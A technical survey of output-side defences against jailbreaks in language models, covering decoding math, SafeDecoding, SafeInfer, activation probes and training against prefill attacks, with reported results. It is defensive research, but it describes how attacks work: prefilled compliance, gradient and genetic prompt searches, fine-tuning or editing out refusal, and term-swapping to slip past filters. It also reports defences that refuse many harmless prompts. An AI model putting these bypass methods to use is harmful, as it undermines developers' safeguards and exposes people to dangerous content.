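# Output-side safeguards against jailbreaks in language models

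## How a language model writes an answer and where a safeguard can act

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models, which developers train to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input or setting that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

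Output-side safeguards act while the model is writing its answer, or on the finished answer before anyone receives it. Some change how likely each possible next word is. Others monitor the network's internal activity, pass the text to a second model that checks for harmful content, or restrict the answer to permitted forms. How each works, and who can switch it off, depends on how a model turns a prompt into text.

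### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. At every step the network takes the whole sequence so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, a proposal for making this step safer, define the probability of the next token as the softmax of these logits. Written out, the softmax formula is:

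p(v | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far, z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. Suppose only three tokens were possible after a harmful request: "Sure" with a logit of 4, "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") with 2, and "As" (the start of "As an AI model") with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

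Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Sure". Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so roughly one answer in six would open with "I" or "As" instead. Software often samples from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt under one setting and comply under another. Xu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which changing only the decoding settings jailbroke many open models.

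The chosen token joins the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the network produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so an unlikely opening, once it is in the text, changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

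A conversation also reaches the model as one long sequence. A fixed layout called the chat template joins the messages and uses special markers to show where the operator's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's turn begin. Model families use different markers. Guidance, a programming tool covered in the survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), lets programmers write general role labels and translates them into the tokens a given model uses. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

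Whoever assembles the sequence can also put text after that marker. A prefill is text at the start of the model's answer, from which the model must continue. It has ordinary uses: a programmer who wants structured data may begin the answer with an opening bracket. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, describe it formally. Without a prefill, the model draws its first token from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. With a prefill of k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the first token that the model itself chooses comes from:

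P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

If the prefill contains an agreement to a harmful request, the model continues from that agreement, and a refusal becomes unlikely.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Developers first train a chat model on a very large body of text. The next stage, which Dong and colleagues call adaptation tuning, has two parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to carry out tasks, and alignment tuning brings its answers closer to human values. Refusal training is part of alignment tuning. Developers collect harmful requests with acceptable and unacceptable answers, then adjust the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) until refusals become the more probable response. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) describes three common methods: training directly on safe answers, training on pairs of a preferred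 and a rejected answer, and reinforcement learning against a model that scores answers.

All three methods shift token probabilities, mostly those of the first few tokens in an answer. After a request like those in the training data, openings such as "I can't" become very likely, while the harmful answer becomes less likely but remains possible. Xu and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a search for the prompt that maximises the probability of an answer serving the attacker's goal. They found that "Sure" dominated the token probabilities of models under attack, but the openings of a refusal were still among the most probable tokens.

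A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether a jailbreak has worked. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) defines the judge as a function that returns 1 if the output fits a given harmful goal and 0 if it does not. The paper notes that most jailbreak research tests attacks on the model alone, while real products often have filters around it. It therefore counts an attack as successful only if the attack also gets past the filters.

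The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that yield a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. It means little without the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests or answers that a safeguard blocks. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 defences on 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Two defences reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but both also rejected all 250 harmless prompts.

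Good refusal training does not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with no added defence, gave harmful help on 3.67% of the harmful prompts. Mia and colleagues then ran nine jailbreak methods on 50 harmful instructions from another collection. Against the undefended system, the attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average, and the most effective method succeeded 76% of the time. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts differ.

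Success rates from separate studies are even harder to compare. Struppek and colleagues count an attack strategy as successful on a request if any one of five variants works, which raises the rate, but they also require two judge models to agree that the answer gives strong help, which lowers it.

An attack that works every time is a bigger problem than one that works once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably extracts detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), refers only to a majority of queries.

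### Why guard the output at all

An attacker can write a harmful request in another language, hide it in a story or spread it across a computer program. These tricks only help the attacker if the harmful content appears somewhere in the answer, so a defender can look for it there.

Kim and colleagues tested this reasoning on a deliberately simple task, keeping a model from writing the word "purple". They fine-tuned three models of 7 billion parameters until all three avoided the word on every ordinary test question. Then they searched for strings of characters that, when added to the prompt, would make the models write it. The models then avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training against such strings gave complete protection at first, but after a new search the models avoided the word less than 9% of the time. Three defences that acted on the prompt, including one that paraphrased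 it, succeeded at most 37.5% of the time against attacks designed to defeat them. A filter that blocks every answer containing "purple" always passes this test, whatever the prompt.

The filter performs best partly because it applies the same rule the experimenters use to define failure. Real harm can't be defined by such a simple rule. Kim and colleagues also used the classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, to filter a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, and it rejected 64.3% of them. Checking the output removes the need to foresee every prompt, but someone still has to define what counts as harmful.

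Secrets such as passwords are the easy case because the defender has a complete list of what must not appear. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave a model three secrets and tested it with an automated attacker that learned from each round. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while 15,000 attacks on the configurations with an output filter produced no recorded leak. They explain that the filter only has to check for a few forbidden strings, however many ways an attack can be phrased, and the possible phrasings are effectively unlimited. The filter and the scoring both looked for exact strings, though, so both would have missed an encoded or reworded leak. Several of the researchers also work for a company that sells security testing, which is another reason to treat the result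 with some caution.

Harmful content can also appear in a form that a filter does not recognise. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that only someone who had also read the prompt could understand the answer. Such disguises tend to make the answers worse, though how much worse varies considerably between attacks.

In other cases the text is harmless and the harm comes from how it is used. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024), which presents a defence that works on the output alone, gives the example of a request for a fake review. The paper also gives a formula for the share of successful jailbreaks caught overall. If a share p of them produce harmless-looking answers, and the output check catches a share a of the others, the system catches (1 − p)a of the total. A check that catches 90% of recognisable cases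 would catch 72% overall if one jailbreak in five produced a harmless-looking answer.

### White-box access for the defender and for the attacker

White-box access means access to a model's weights, internal activity and token probabilities. Attackers and defenders can both have it, but it helps them in very different ways.

A defender with white-box access runs the model and can step in at any token. In the three-token example, adding 3 to the logit of "I" raises its probability from 11% to 72%, so the answer will probably open as a refusal. The defender can also read the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token on the way to the logits. The simplest instrument for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum over activations that the defender trains to detect one property. Cunningham and colleagues give the basic form for harmful content as:

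p(harmful | x₁, …, xₜ) = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

The list ψₜ holds the activations at token t, from one layer or from several joined end to end. W contains one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. W and b are learned from conversations labeled harmful or harmless. The model already computes the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute to produce a score at every token.

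An attacker with white-box access typically has a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The attacker runs the decoding loop and can leave out any part of it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that such users can trivially disable filters outside the model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) assumes that once other people run a model locally, its developer cannot control how they configure it.

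Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, but an attacker can remove them too. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *INSEP* that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. A quicker method is to edit that direction out of the weights.

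An attacker between these two positions knows the weights, but somebody else runs the system. Kim and colleagues tested "purple" under that condition. They used the weights to compute the strings but could change only the prompt, so the output filter stayed in place.

The table lists the points where a safeguard can act on an answer. The last column assumes that the user runs the published weights with software they choose.

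| Where it acts | What the safeguard does | Access the defender needs | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Raises or lowers the chances of particular tokens before decoding picks one | Logits at each step | No: the user supplies the decoding software |
| Learned behaviour | Makes refusal more likely through training, at the start of an answer or partway through | Weights, and the means to train them | In part: it comes with the weights, but fine-tuning or direct editing can remove it |
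| Internal activity | Reads activations with a probe, or alters them as the model writes | Activations at each step | No: the probe and the altering code are separate from the weights |
| Text classifier | Scores the answer for harmful content, either complete or as it is being written | The text; to stop an answer midway, also control over its delivery | No: the user can leave the classifier out |
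| Permitted outputs | Forbids tokens that break a format, or releases only replies from a fixed set | Logits to forbid tokens; only the text to check against a fixed set | No: the user can lift the restriction |

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides a wider field into six stages. Two of them deal only with the prompt, by screening or rewriting it. The "inference" stage covers both token probabilities and internal activity, and a separate stage covers systems in which a second model revises the answer.

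Mia and colleagues observe that safeguards built on logits or activations are often specific to one architecture and transfer poorly to other models. A text classifier is easier to use with other models, but it can use only the information in the text. If the model has already sent a message or changed a file through a connected tool, blocking the final answer does not undo that action.

A company that serves a model from its own machines can use the safeguards in every row of the table at once. Sharma and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Skilled attackers can still defeat layered safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

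For open-weight models, a "no" in the last column means that a determined user can remove the safeguard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users probably lack the skill or incentive to try, and the main concern is highly motivated attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still recommend releasing classifiers alongside the weights, because the classifiers prevent accidental misuse and give other developers something to build on. Against determined users, they consider it more reliable to filter hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt.

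## Changing the probabilities of the next tokens

SafeDecoding, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on the fact that tokens that could begin a refusal remain among the likely next tokens during a jailbreak. Before the model picks a token, the method raises the probability of these tokens and lowers the probability of tokens that agree to the request. The original tests used models from 2023 that are small by current standards, but researchers have continued to borrow from the method and compare their own methods with it.

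Xu and colleagues use a second model, the expert, to determine which token probabilities to raise or lower. The expert is a copy of the original model trained to refuse harmful requests more firmly. A fixed list of words to promote would be too crude, because "I" and "As" also begin many harmless answers, and the defender doesn't know what an attacker will ask for.

### SafeDecoding step by step

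Building the expert takes very little data. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, such as fraud and weapons, and had the original model answer each query twice. They used GPT-4 to check the answers and kept only explicit refusals, so the training set has at most 72 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning took less than a minute per model.

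The refusals come from the original model because refusals from a public dataset could make the expert's most likely opening tokens diverge from the original model's. Mixing the two could then produce ungrammatical or meaningless text.

When a prompt arrives, both models compute probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding first settles which tokens it will consider. It takes the k most probable tokens from each model, keeps those that appear on both lists, and raises k until they have at least c tokens in common:

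V⁽ᶜ⁾ = Vᵏ ∩ V′ᵏ, for the smallest k that gives |V⁽ᶜ⁾| ≥ c

Here Vᵏ is the original model's list and V′ᵏ is the expert's. Xu and colleagues set c to 5. The original model was trained on far more text, so its list should contain good openings for answers to ordinary questions. The expert's list should contain refusals when the request is harmful.

Each token x on the shared list then gets a new value:

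P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

The formula is P = p + α(p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability for a token, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the shift. P equals p when α = 0 and p′ when α = 1. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which gives P = 3p′ − 2p, a shift three times the difference between the expert's probability and the original.

SafeDecoding does this for only the first two tokens, and then the original model continues alone with ordinary decoding. Applying the formula at every token would take more computation and make the answers overcautious. Xu and colleagues expected two tokens to be enough because earlier research had found that an attacker only needs to make a model start by agreeing to get the harmful answer.

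The table shows made-up probabilities for two prompts. One is a harmful request under a jailbreak, and the other asks how to bake bread. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example limits each model to the same five tokens.

| Prompt | Token | Original model, p | Expert, p′ | P with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Sure | 0.80 | 0.03 | −1.51 |
| Harmful | Here | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Harmful | I | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1.98 |
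| Harmful | Sorry | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Harmful | As | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Harmless | Sure | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Harmless | To | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmless | Here | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | Bread | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Harmless | Sorry | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

On the harmful prompt, "I" moves from third place to first, and the answer will probably open with "I can't". On the bread question, "Sure" stays ahead, so greedy decoding still gives a recipe. But "Sorry" rises from 3% to 30%, more than twice the probability the expert gives it. If the expert were slightly more likely to refuse, giving "Sure" 0.42 and "Sorry" 0.15, the new values would be 0.26 and 0.39, and the system would refuse the bread question even though both models rate "Sure" above "Sorry".

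Two values in the table are negative, so they can't be probabilities. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the values to add up to 1, which these already do. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) mention softmax as one way to normalise them in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*. On the harmful prompt, softmax gives "I" about 65% but leaves "Sure" and "Here" with a combined 10%. Setting negative values to zero and rescaling the rest gives "I" 76% and rules out both "Sure" and "Here".

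Greedy decoding selects "I" however negative values are handled. With random sampling, the handling matters, and setting negative values to zero is safer. Even then, sampling can select a token with a small positive value. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as top-p sampling drew from a larger set of tokens, because that set again included harmful tokens whose probabilities had been reduced.

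### The original test

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six existing jailbreak methods, mainly on Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusal training, and Llama2-7B, which refuses much more readily. GCG uses the model's gradients (how its output changes with each input token) to search for effective strings. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR and SAP30 have a language model write or revise them. The other two, DeepInception and a collection of templates, put the request in a ready-made framing.

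On Vicuna, the attacks succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without a defence and 0% to 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. On Llama2, the most effective attack succeeded 32% of the time without a defence, and no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding increased the time to generate each token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama2. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates answers to ordinary tasks from 1 to 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama2.

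The expert cannot replace the original model. Used alone on Vicuna, it scored 3.46 on MT-Bench because it also refused many harmless prompts. It was also less effective against PAIR, which succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 4% against SafeDecoding.

The low attack success rates need a closer look. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the answer contained any phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". SafeDecoding makes the model open with exactly such phrases, so this measure favours it. They report that 31 of 250 responses, about 12%, refused at first and then went on to comply. The search for refusal phrases would count those as successful defences. (The next section covers refusals that fail after the first tokens.)

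As a partial check against this error, GPT-4 also rated the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The two measures agree well on Vicuna, where average ratings under SafeDecoding were between 1.08 and 1.44. They disagree on Guanaco, another 7-billion-parameter model, where DeepInception succeeded only 2% of the time according to the phrase search but the average harm rating was 2.54. If 98% of the answers had been harmless and the rest as harmful as possible, the average would have been 1.08, so many answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and something harmful.

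SafeDecoding also did poorly on Dolphin, a version of Llama2 without refusal training. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and PAIR's success rate fell only from 82% to 64%. Xu and colleagues had to instruct Dolphin to refuse before they could collect any refusals to train its expert model. The method amplifies an existing tendency to refuse, so it does little for a model without one.

Xu and colleagues report no adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, in this case SafeDecoding. They expect attackers to develop some, and suggest choosing α and the number of protected tokens at random to make such attacks harder. This would hide the exact settings, but it would not help against an attack that produces harmful content long after the protected tokens.

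### What other researchers found

Several groups have since compared their own methods with SafeDecoding, including Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) in *SafeInfer*. Mia and colleagues (2026) also tested it in a comparison of defences, but did not propose a method of their own. The table shows the four attacks that all three studies tried. Each cell gives the attack's success rate without a defence, then with SafeDecoding.

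| Attack | Vicuna-7B, Xu and colleagues | Llama2-7B, Xu and colleagues | Llama2-7B, Banerjee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 37% → 13% | 0% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 44% → 9% | 76% → 28% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 52% → 10% | 22% → 16% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 29% → 8% | 42% → 44% |

Attack success rates differ widely between studies even without a safeguard. AutoDAN succeeded against the undefended Llama2-7B 2% of the time in one study and 44% in another. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers instead of searching for phrases, which may explain part of the difference. Scoring can have a large effect. *DETAM* (2025), which proposes a different safeguard, reports that jailbreaks from a collection called WildJailbreak succeeded against Vicuna with SafeDecoding 35.0% of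 the time under one scoring method and 10.5% under another.

The newest results for SafeDecoding are the weakest. Across nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Mia and colleagues found that it reduced the average success rate from 34% to 17.56%. It did nothing against DeepInception, which it had stopped completely in Xu and colleagues' tests. Self-Reminder, which adds to the prompt a request to answer responsibly, brought the average down to 6.44%. On Vicuna, the same reminder had left success rates between 35% and 100%. Newer models may follow such instructions better, in which case part of SafeDecoding's original lead came from Vicuna's weakness at following them.

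SafeDecoding has a more basic weakness against prefills. Wang and colleagues tested harmful prefills of 10 to 40 tokens. With 20 tokens, the attack succeeded against Llama2-7B 34.2% of the time without a defence and 34.6% with SafeDecoding. Against Vicuna, it succeeded 68.8% of the time with or without SafeDecoding. The expert has learned to refuse at the start of an answer. Once the text contains twenty tokens of compliance, the expert probably continues much as the original model does, which leaves little difference p′ − p for SafeDecoding to amplify.

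Harmless requests are also refused more often, though estimates of the increase vary. XSTest is a benchmark of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a computer process. On Llama2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that false refusals rose from 20.0% to 28.4% when a model judged the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when they searched for refusal phrases. Banerjee and colleagues report a rise from 17.83% to 80.30%, but their written definition appears to count full compliance as refusal, so that figure is hard to interpret. The judged rise of about eight points is the most useful estimate, because a phrase search can count an answer that apologizes and then helps as a refusal.

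SafeDecoding's side effects vary among newer models. With Llama-3.1-8B, Mia and colleagues measured almost no loss of quality and slightly fewer false refusals. With Qwen3.5-4B, false refusals rose from 2.4% to 15.6%, and the rating for response quality fell from 67.3% to 40.5%. The average number of tokens the model used to reason before answering fell from about 1,020 to 11. SafeDecoding seems to have made the model skip its reasoning stage. The first two tokens such a model writes belong to its reasoning rather than its answer, so the original method can't be used unchanged.

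### Subtracting a harmful model

SafeInfer uses an expert trained to be harmful rather than safe. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and they subtract this copy's tendencies from the original model's probabilities.

First, though, they alter the model's internal activity. They show the model harmful questions with safe answers, record the average output of selected attention heads (the parts of the network that carry information between tokens), and sum these averages into one "safety vector". During generation, the system adds half of this vector to the activations at the ninth layer. The next-token distribution after this change is M′.

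The subtraction uses M′ together with the harmful model's distribution U. For each token, the system takes whichever of the two probabilities is higher and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives a combined distribution C, and the final value of a token is:

S(x) = M′(x) − λ · C(x), where C(x) = max(M′(x), U(x)) / Σ_w max(M′(w), U(w))

Banerjee and colleagues set λ to 0.99. Suppose M′ gives "Sure" and "Sorry" 50% each, while the harmful model gives them 90% and 10%. C is then about 0.64 for "Sure" and 0.36 for "Sorry". The final values are −0.14 and 0.15, so "Sorry" ranks first. If both models give the same probabilities for a harmless question, C equals M′ and every value shrinks to 1% of its original size. The tokens keep their order, so the greedy answer doesn't change.

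Unlike SafeDecoding, SafeInfer keeps changing the probabilities after the second token. On Llama2-7B without either defense, five jailbreak methods succeeded 29% to 52% of the time on requests from the benchmark AdvBench. SafeInfer reduced this to between 0% and 7%, and SafeDecoding to between 5% and 13%. By the SafeInfer paper's measure, false refusals rose only from 17.83% to 20.09%, and scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

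Most of the protection comes from the subtraction. On a set of harmful questions about technology, Llama2 gave harmful answers to 43.00% with neither step, 45.57% with the safety vector alone, 8.85% with the subtraction alone, and 6.14% with both. Mistral-7B, which has weaker refusal training, still gave harmful answers to 48.28% of these questions with both steps.

Banerjee and colleagues used their own benchmark, HarmEval, to build both the safe examples and the harmful model's training data, then tested on it too, so the very low rates there (0% to 2% under jailbreaks) are weak evidence that the method works. The method also requires its builder to create a model that readily answers harmful questions and keep it running alongside the real one. Anyone who stole that model could get harmful answers without a jailbreak.

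### Scoring candidate tokens

*Root Defence Strategies* (Zeng, Shang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second language model with a small classifier. At every step, the original model proposes its k most probable tokens, and the classifier decides which of them to use.

The classifier is a linear probe on a compressed version of the model's activations, and it learns from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. When Zeng and colleagues applied it to the model's answers, it could not sort individual tokens into harmful and harmless. But after a harmful request, tokens that began a refusal scored closer to the "harmful request" side than tokens that complied. The method therefore compares the candidate tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest.

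The classifier needs each candidate's activations to score it, and running the whole network once per candidate to get them slowed Vicuna-7B from 41.7 to 21.3 tokens per second. Zeng and colleagues instead trained a small add-on to predict the activations, using one fully connected layer and one layer of the same kind as those in the original network. This raised the speed to 73.2 tokens per second. That is faster than the undefended model, but the undefended model ran without the add-on, so the safeguard itself does not increase speed.

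On Vicuna-7B, compliance with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark fell from 89% to 16% under the new method, compared with 21% under SafeDecoding. The methods differed much more on harmless XSTest prompts. Measured by a search for refusal phrases, the model refused none of them under the new method and 64% under SafeDecoding. The main tests used plain harmful requests without jailbreak prompts, so they do not show how the method performs against an attacker who tries to bypass it.

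Choosing token by token can also produce odd text. One sample answer about stealing a car begins as if to explain the best way, but continues that it "is not advisable". A few sentences after this correction, the answer recommends ways to "access a car without permission", such as renting one. Zeng and colleagues also point out that if none of the k candidates starts a refusal, the classifier cannot choose one.

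A reward model offers a more general form of the same guidance. It scores how safe or useful an answer is, normally once the answer is complete, so the builder needs an estimate V of the final score for each possible continuation. One standard way to use it multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with V:

p_guided(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · V(x))

β sets the strength of the adjustment, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 and an estimated safety of 0.1, while "Sorry" has 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 4, the probability of "Sorry" rises to about 73%. Because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, it never produces negative values, but it can't make a token likely if its original probability is practically zero. The method depends on how accurately V predicts the way a half-finished sentence will continue.

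### Choices for a builder

Published methods differ in which tokens they steer, how strongly they steer them, and whether they run a second model. The last column of the table below gives each group's own results. The groups tested different models and attacks, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Which tokens | What runs alongside | Reported attack success, before and after |
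|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues | Adds the difference between an expert and the original | First two | Copy fine-tuned to refuse | Vicuna-7B, six jailbreaks: 40–100% → 0–9% |
| SafeInfer, Banerjee and colleagues | Adds a safety vector, subtracts a harmful model's tendencies | All | Copy fine-tuned on harmful answers | Llama2-7B, five jailbreaks: 29–52% → 0–7% |
| Root Defence Strategies, Zeng and colleagues | Re-ranks the k most probable tokens | All | Small classifier and an add-on that predicts activations | Vicuna-7B, plain harmful requests: 89% → 16% |
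| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, Wang and colleagues | Switches between two ways of combining models | All | Expert with 1.1 billion parameters | Llama2-7B, 20-token prefill: 34.2% → 5.8% |

Steering only the opening takes little compute and leaves the rest of a harmless answer unsteered. It is enough against attacks that work by getting the model to agree. But the prefill results show that it does little once a harmful answer has begun, so a system that lets callers write the start of an answer needs protection that extends further into the answer. This also requires an expert model that can refuse partway through. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to recover from harmful beginnings, whereas SafeDecoding's expert was trained only on answers that refuse from the first word.

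The choice of permitted tokens matters as much as their position. SafeDecoding's shared list can exclude a refusal if the original model gives it too low a probability. Wang and colleagues avoid this by switching between two kinds of list, depending on how often the expert and the combined system agree on the next token. While they mostly agree, the method uses tokens that both the expert and the original model rank highly, and it can fall back on the original model's top tokens. When agreement drops, it pools the top tokens of both models, so the list can include a refusal that only the expert ranks highly. The system checks agreement every few tokens.

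No value of α suits every pair of models. Xu and colleagues found on Vicuna that attack success stopped falling once α reached 3, but their expert was a close copy of the original model. When Wang and colleagues applied the same formula at every token with their much smaller expert, a high α badly damaged the larger model's ability to solve maths problems, and a low one gave too little protection. Their switching method uses an α of 0.3 in the normal mode and 0.8 in the safety mode for Llama2, and 0.45 and 2 for Vicuna. A builder should tune α on harmless prompts that sound dangerous as well as on attacks, because a slightly overcautious expert can make the model refuse those harmless prompts.

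A second model can add little memory use and computing time. SafeDecoding's expert can share most of its weights with the original model, and it runs for only two tokens. A small expert can save time through speculative sampling, in which the small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Wang and colleagues reduced the time per token by 11% on Llama2-7B and by 29% on Llama2-13B. The small model must use the same vocabulary as the large one, and it can reduce the large one's accuracy. Llama2-13B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

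Another way to limit the damage is to steer the large model using only the difference between two small ones. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small base model and a safety-tuned version of it. The small models' general lack of knowledge largely cancels out because both share it.

Recent methods are also designed to intervene only when necessary. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) keeps an expert that takes little compute to train, but uses the activity of a single neuron to determine when to bring it in. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* uses no expert. It computes gradients for the prompt with respect to one token of agreement and one of refusal, and if these indicate that the prompt is unsafe, it fixes the first one or two tokens as a refusal. This guarantees that the answer opens with a refusal under any sampling method. Harmless prompts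 that pass the check keep their original probabilities, but those flagged by mistake are always refused, and harmful prompts that the detector misses get no protection.

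## Letting the model abandon a harmful answer partway through

SafeDecoding does little once a harmful answer has begun, and ordinary refusal training has much the same weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that this training mostly changes how an answer opens, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. A developer can train the model to stop midway or run separate code that interrupts the answer.

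### Why refusal training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models with the base models they came from, which had no refusal training. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, at each position in the answer, how far the chat model's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's. Their measure was the KL divergence:

D = Σ_v p_chat(v) · log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

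The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the chat model starts with a refusal token with 95% probability and the base model does so with 10% probability, D is about 2.0. Twenty tokens later, if the chat model gives the next harmful token a 90% probability and the base model gives it 88%, D is about 0.002. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that.

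A second experiment shows why so small a change is enough. When Qi and colleagues made the base models open their answers with a refusal phrase, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

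The usual training methods don't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't give three steps of a bomb recipe and then refuse to continue. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these open with refusals, harmful beginnings rarely appear and so are rarely penalized. Training can bring the probability of a whole harmful answer close to zero by making its first token nearly impossible, while leaving the remaining tokens as likely as before once the first is in place. An attacker who supplies the first tokens removes this protection. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40.

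Fine-tuning also undoes refusals at the start of an answer. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues then limited how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens. An attack that fine-tuned the model on harmful examples succeeded 4.6% of the time with this limit and 88.9% without it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could impose such a limit.

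*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) attributes the effect of a prefill mainly to a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text in the way it began, rather than to weak safety training. In a base model, which has no refusal training for a prefill to suppress, blocking the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%.

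### Training on answers that turn into refusals

The most direct remedy is to train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Training cuts the harmful answer off after k tokens and teaches the model to produce the refusal from there. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The texts that switch partway read strangely, with the first step of a recipe running straight into "I cannot fulfill your request". No human annotator would write such a text, so ordinary training data doesn't contain it.

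Training only on refusals would make the model refuse too much, so Qi and colleagues mixed in harmless instructions x′ with the original model's own answers y′. The training minimises the average of:

α · [−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(y′ | x′)]

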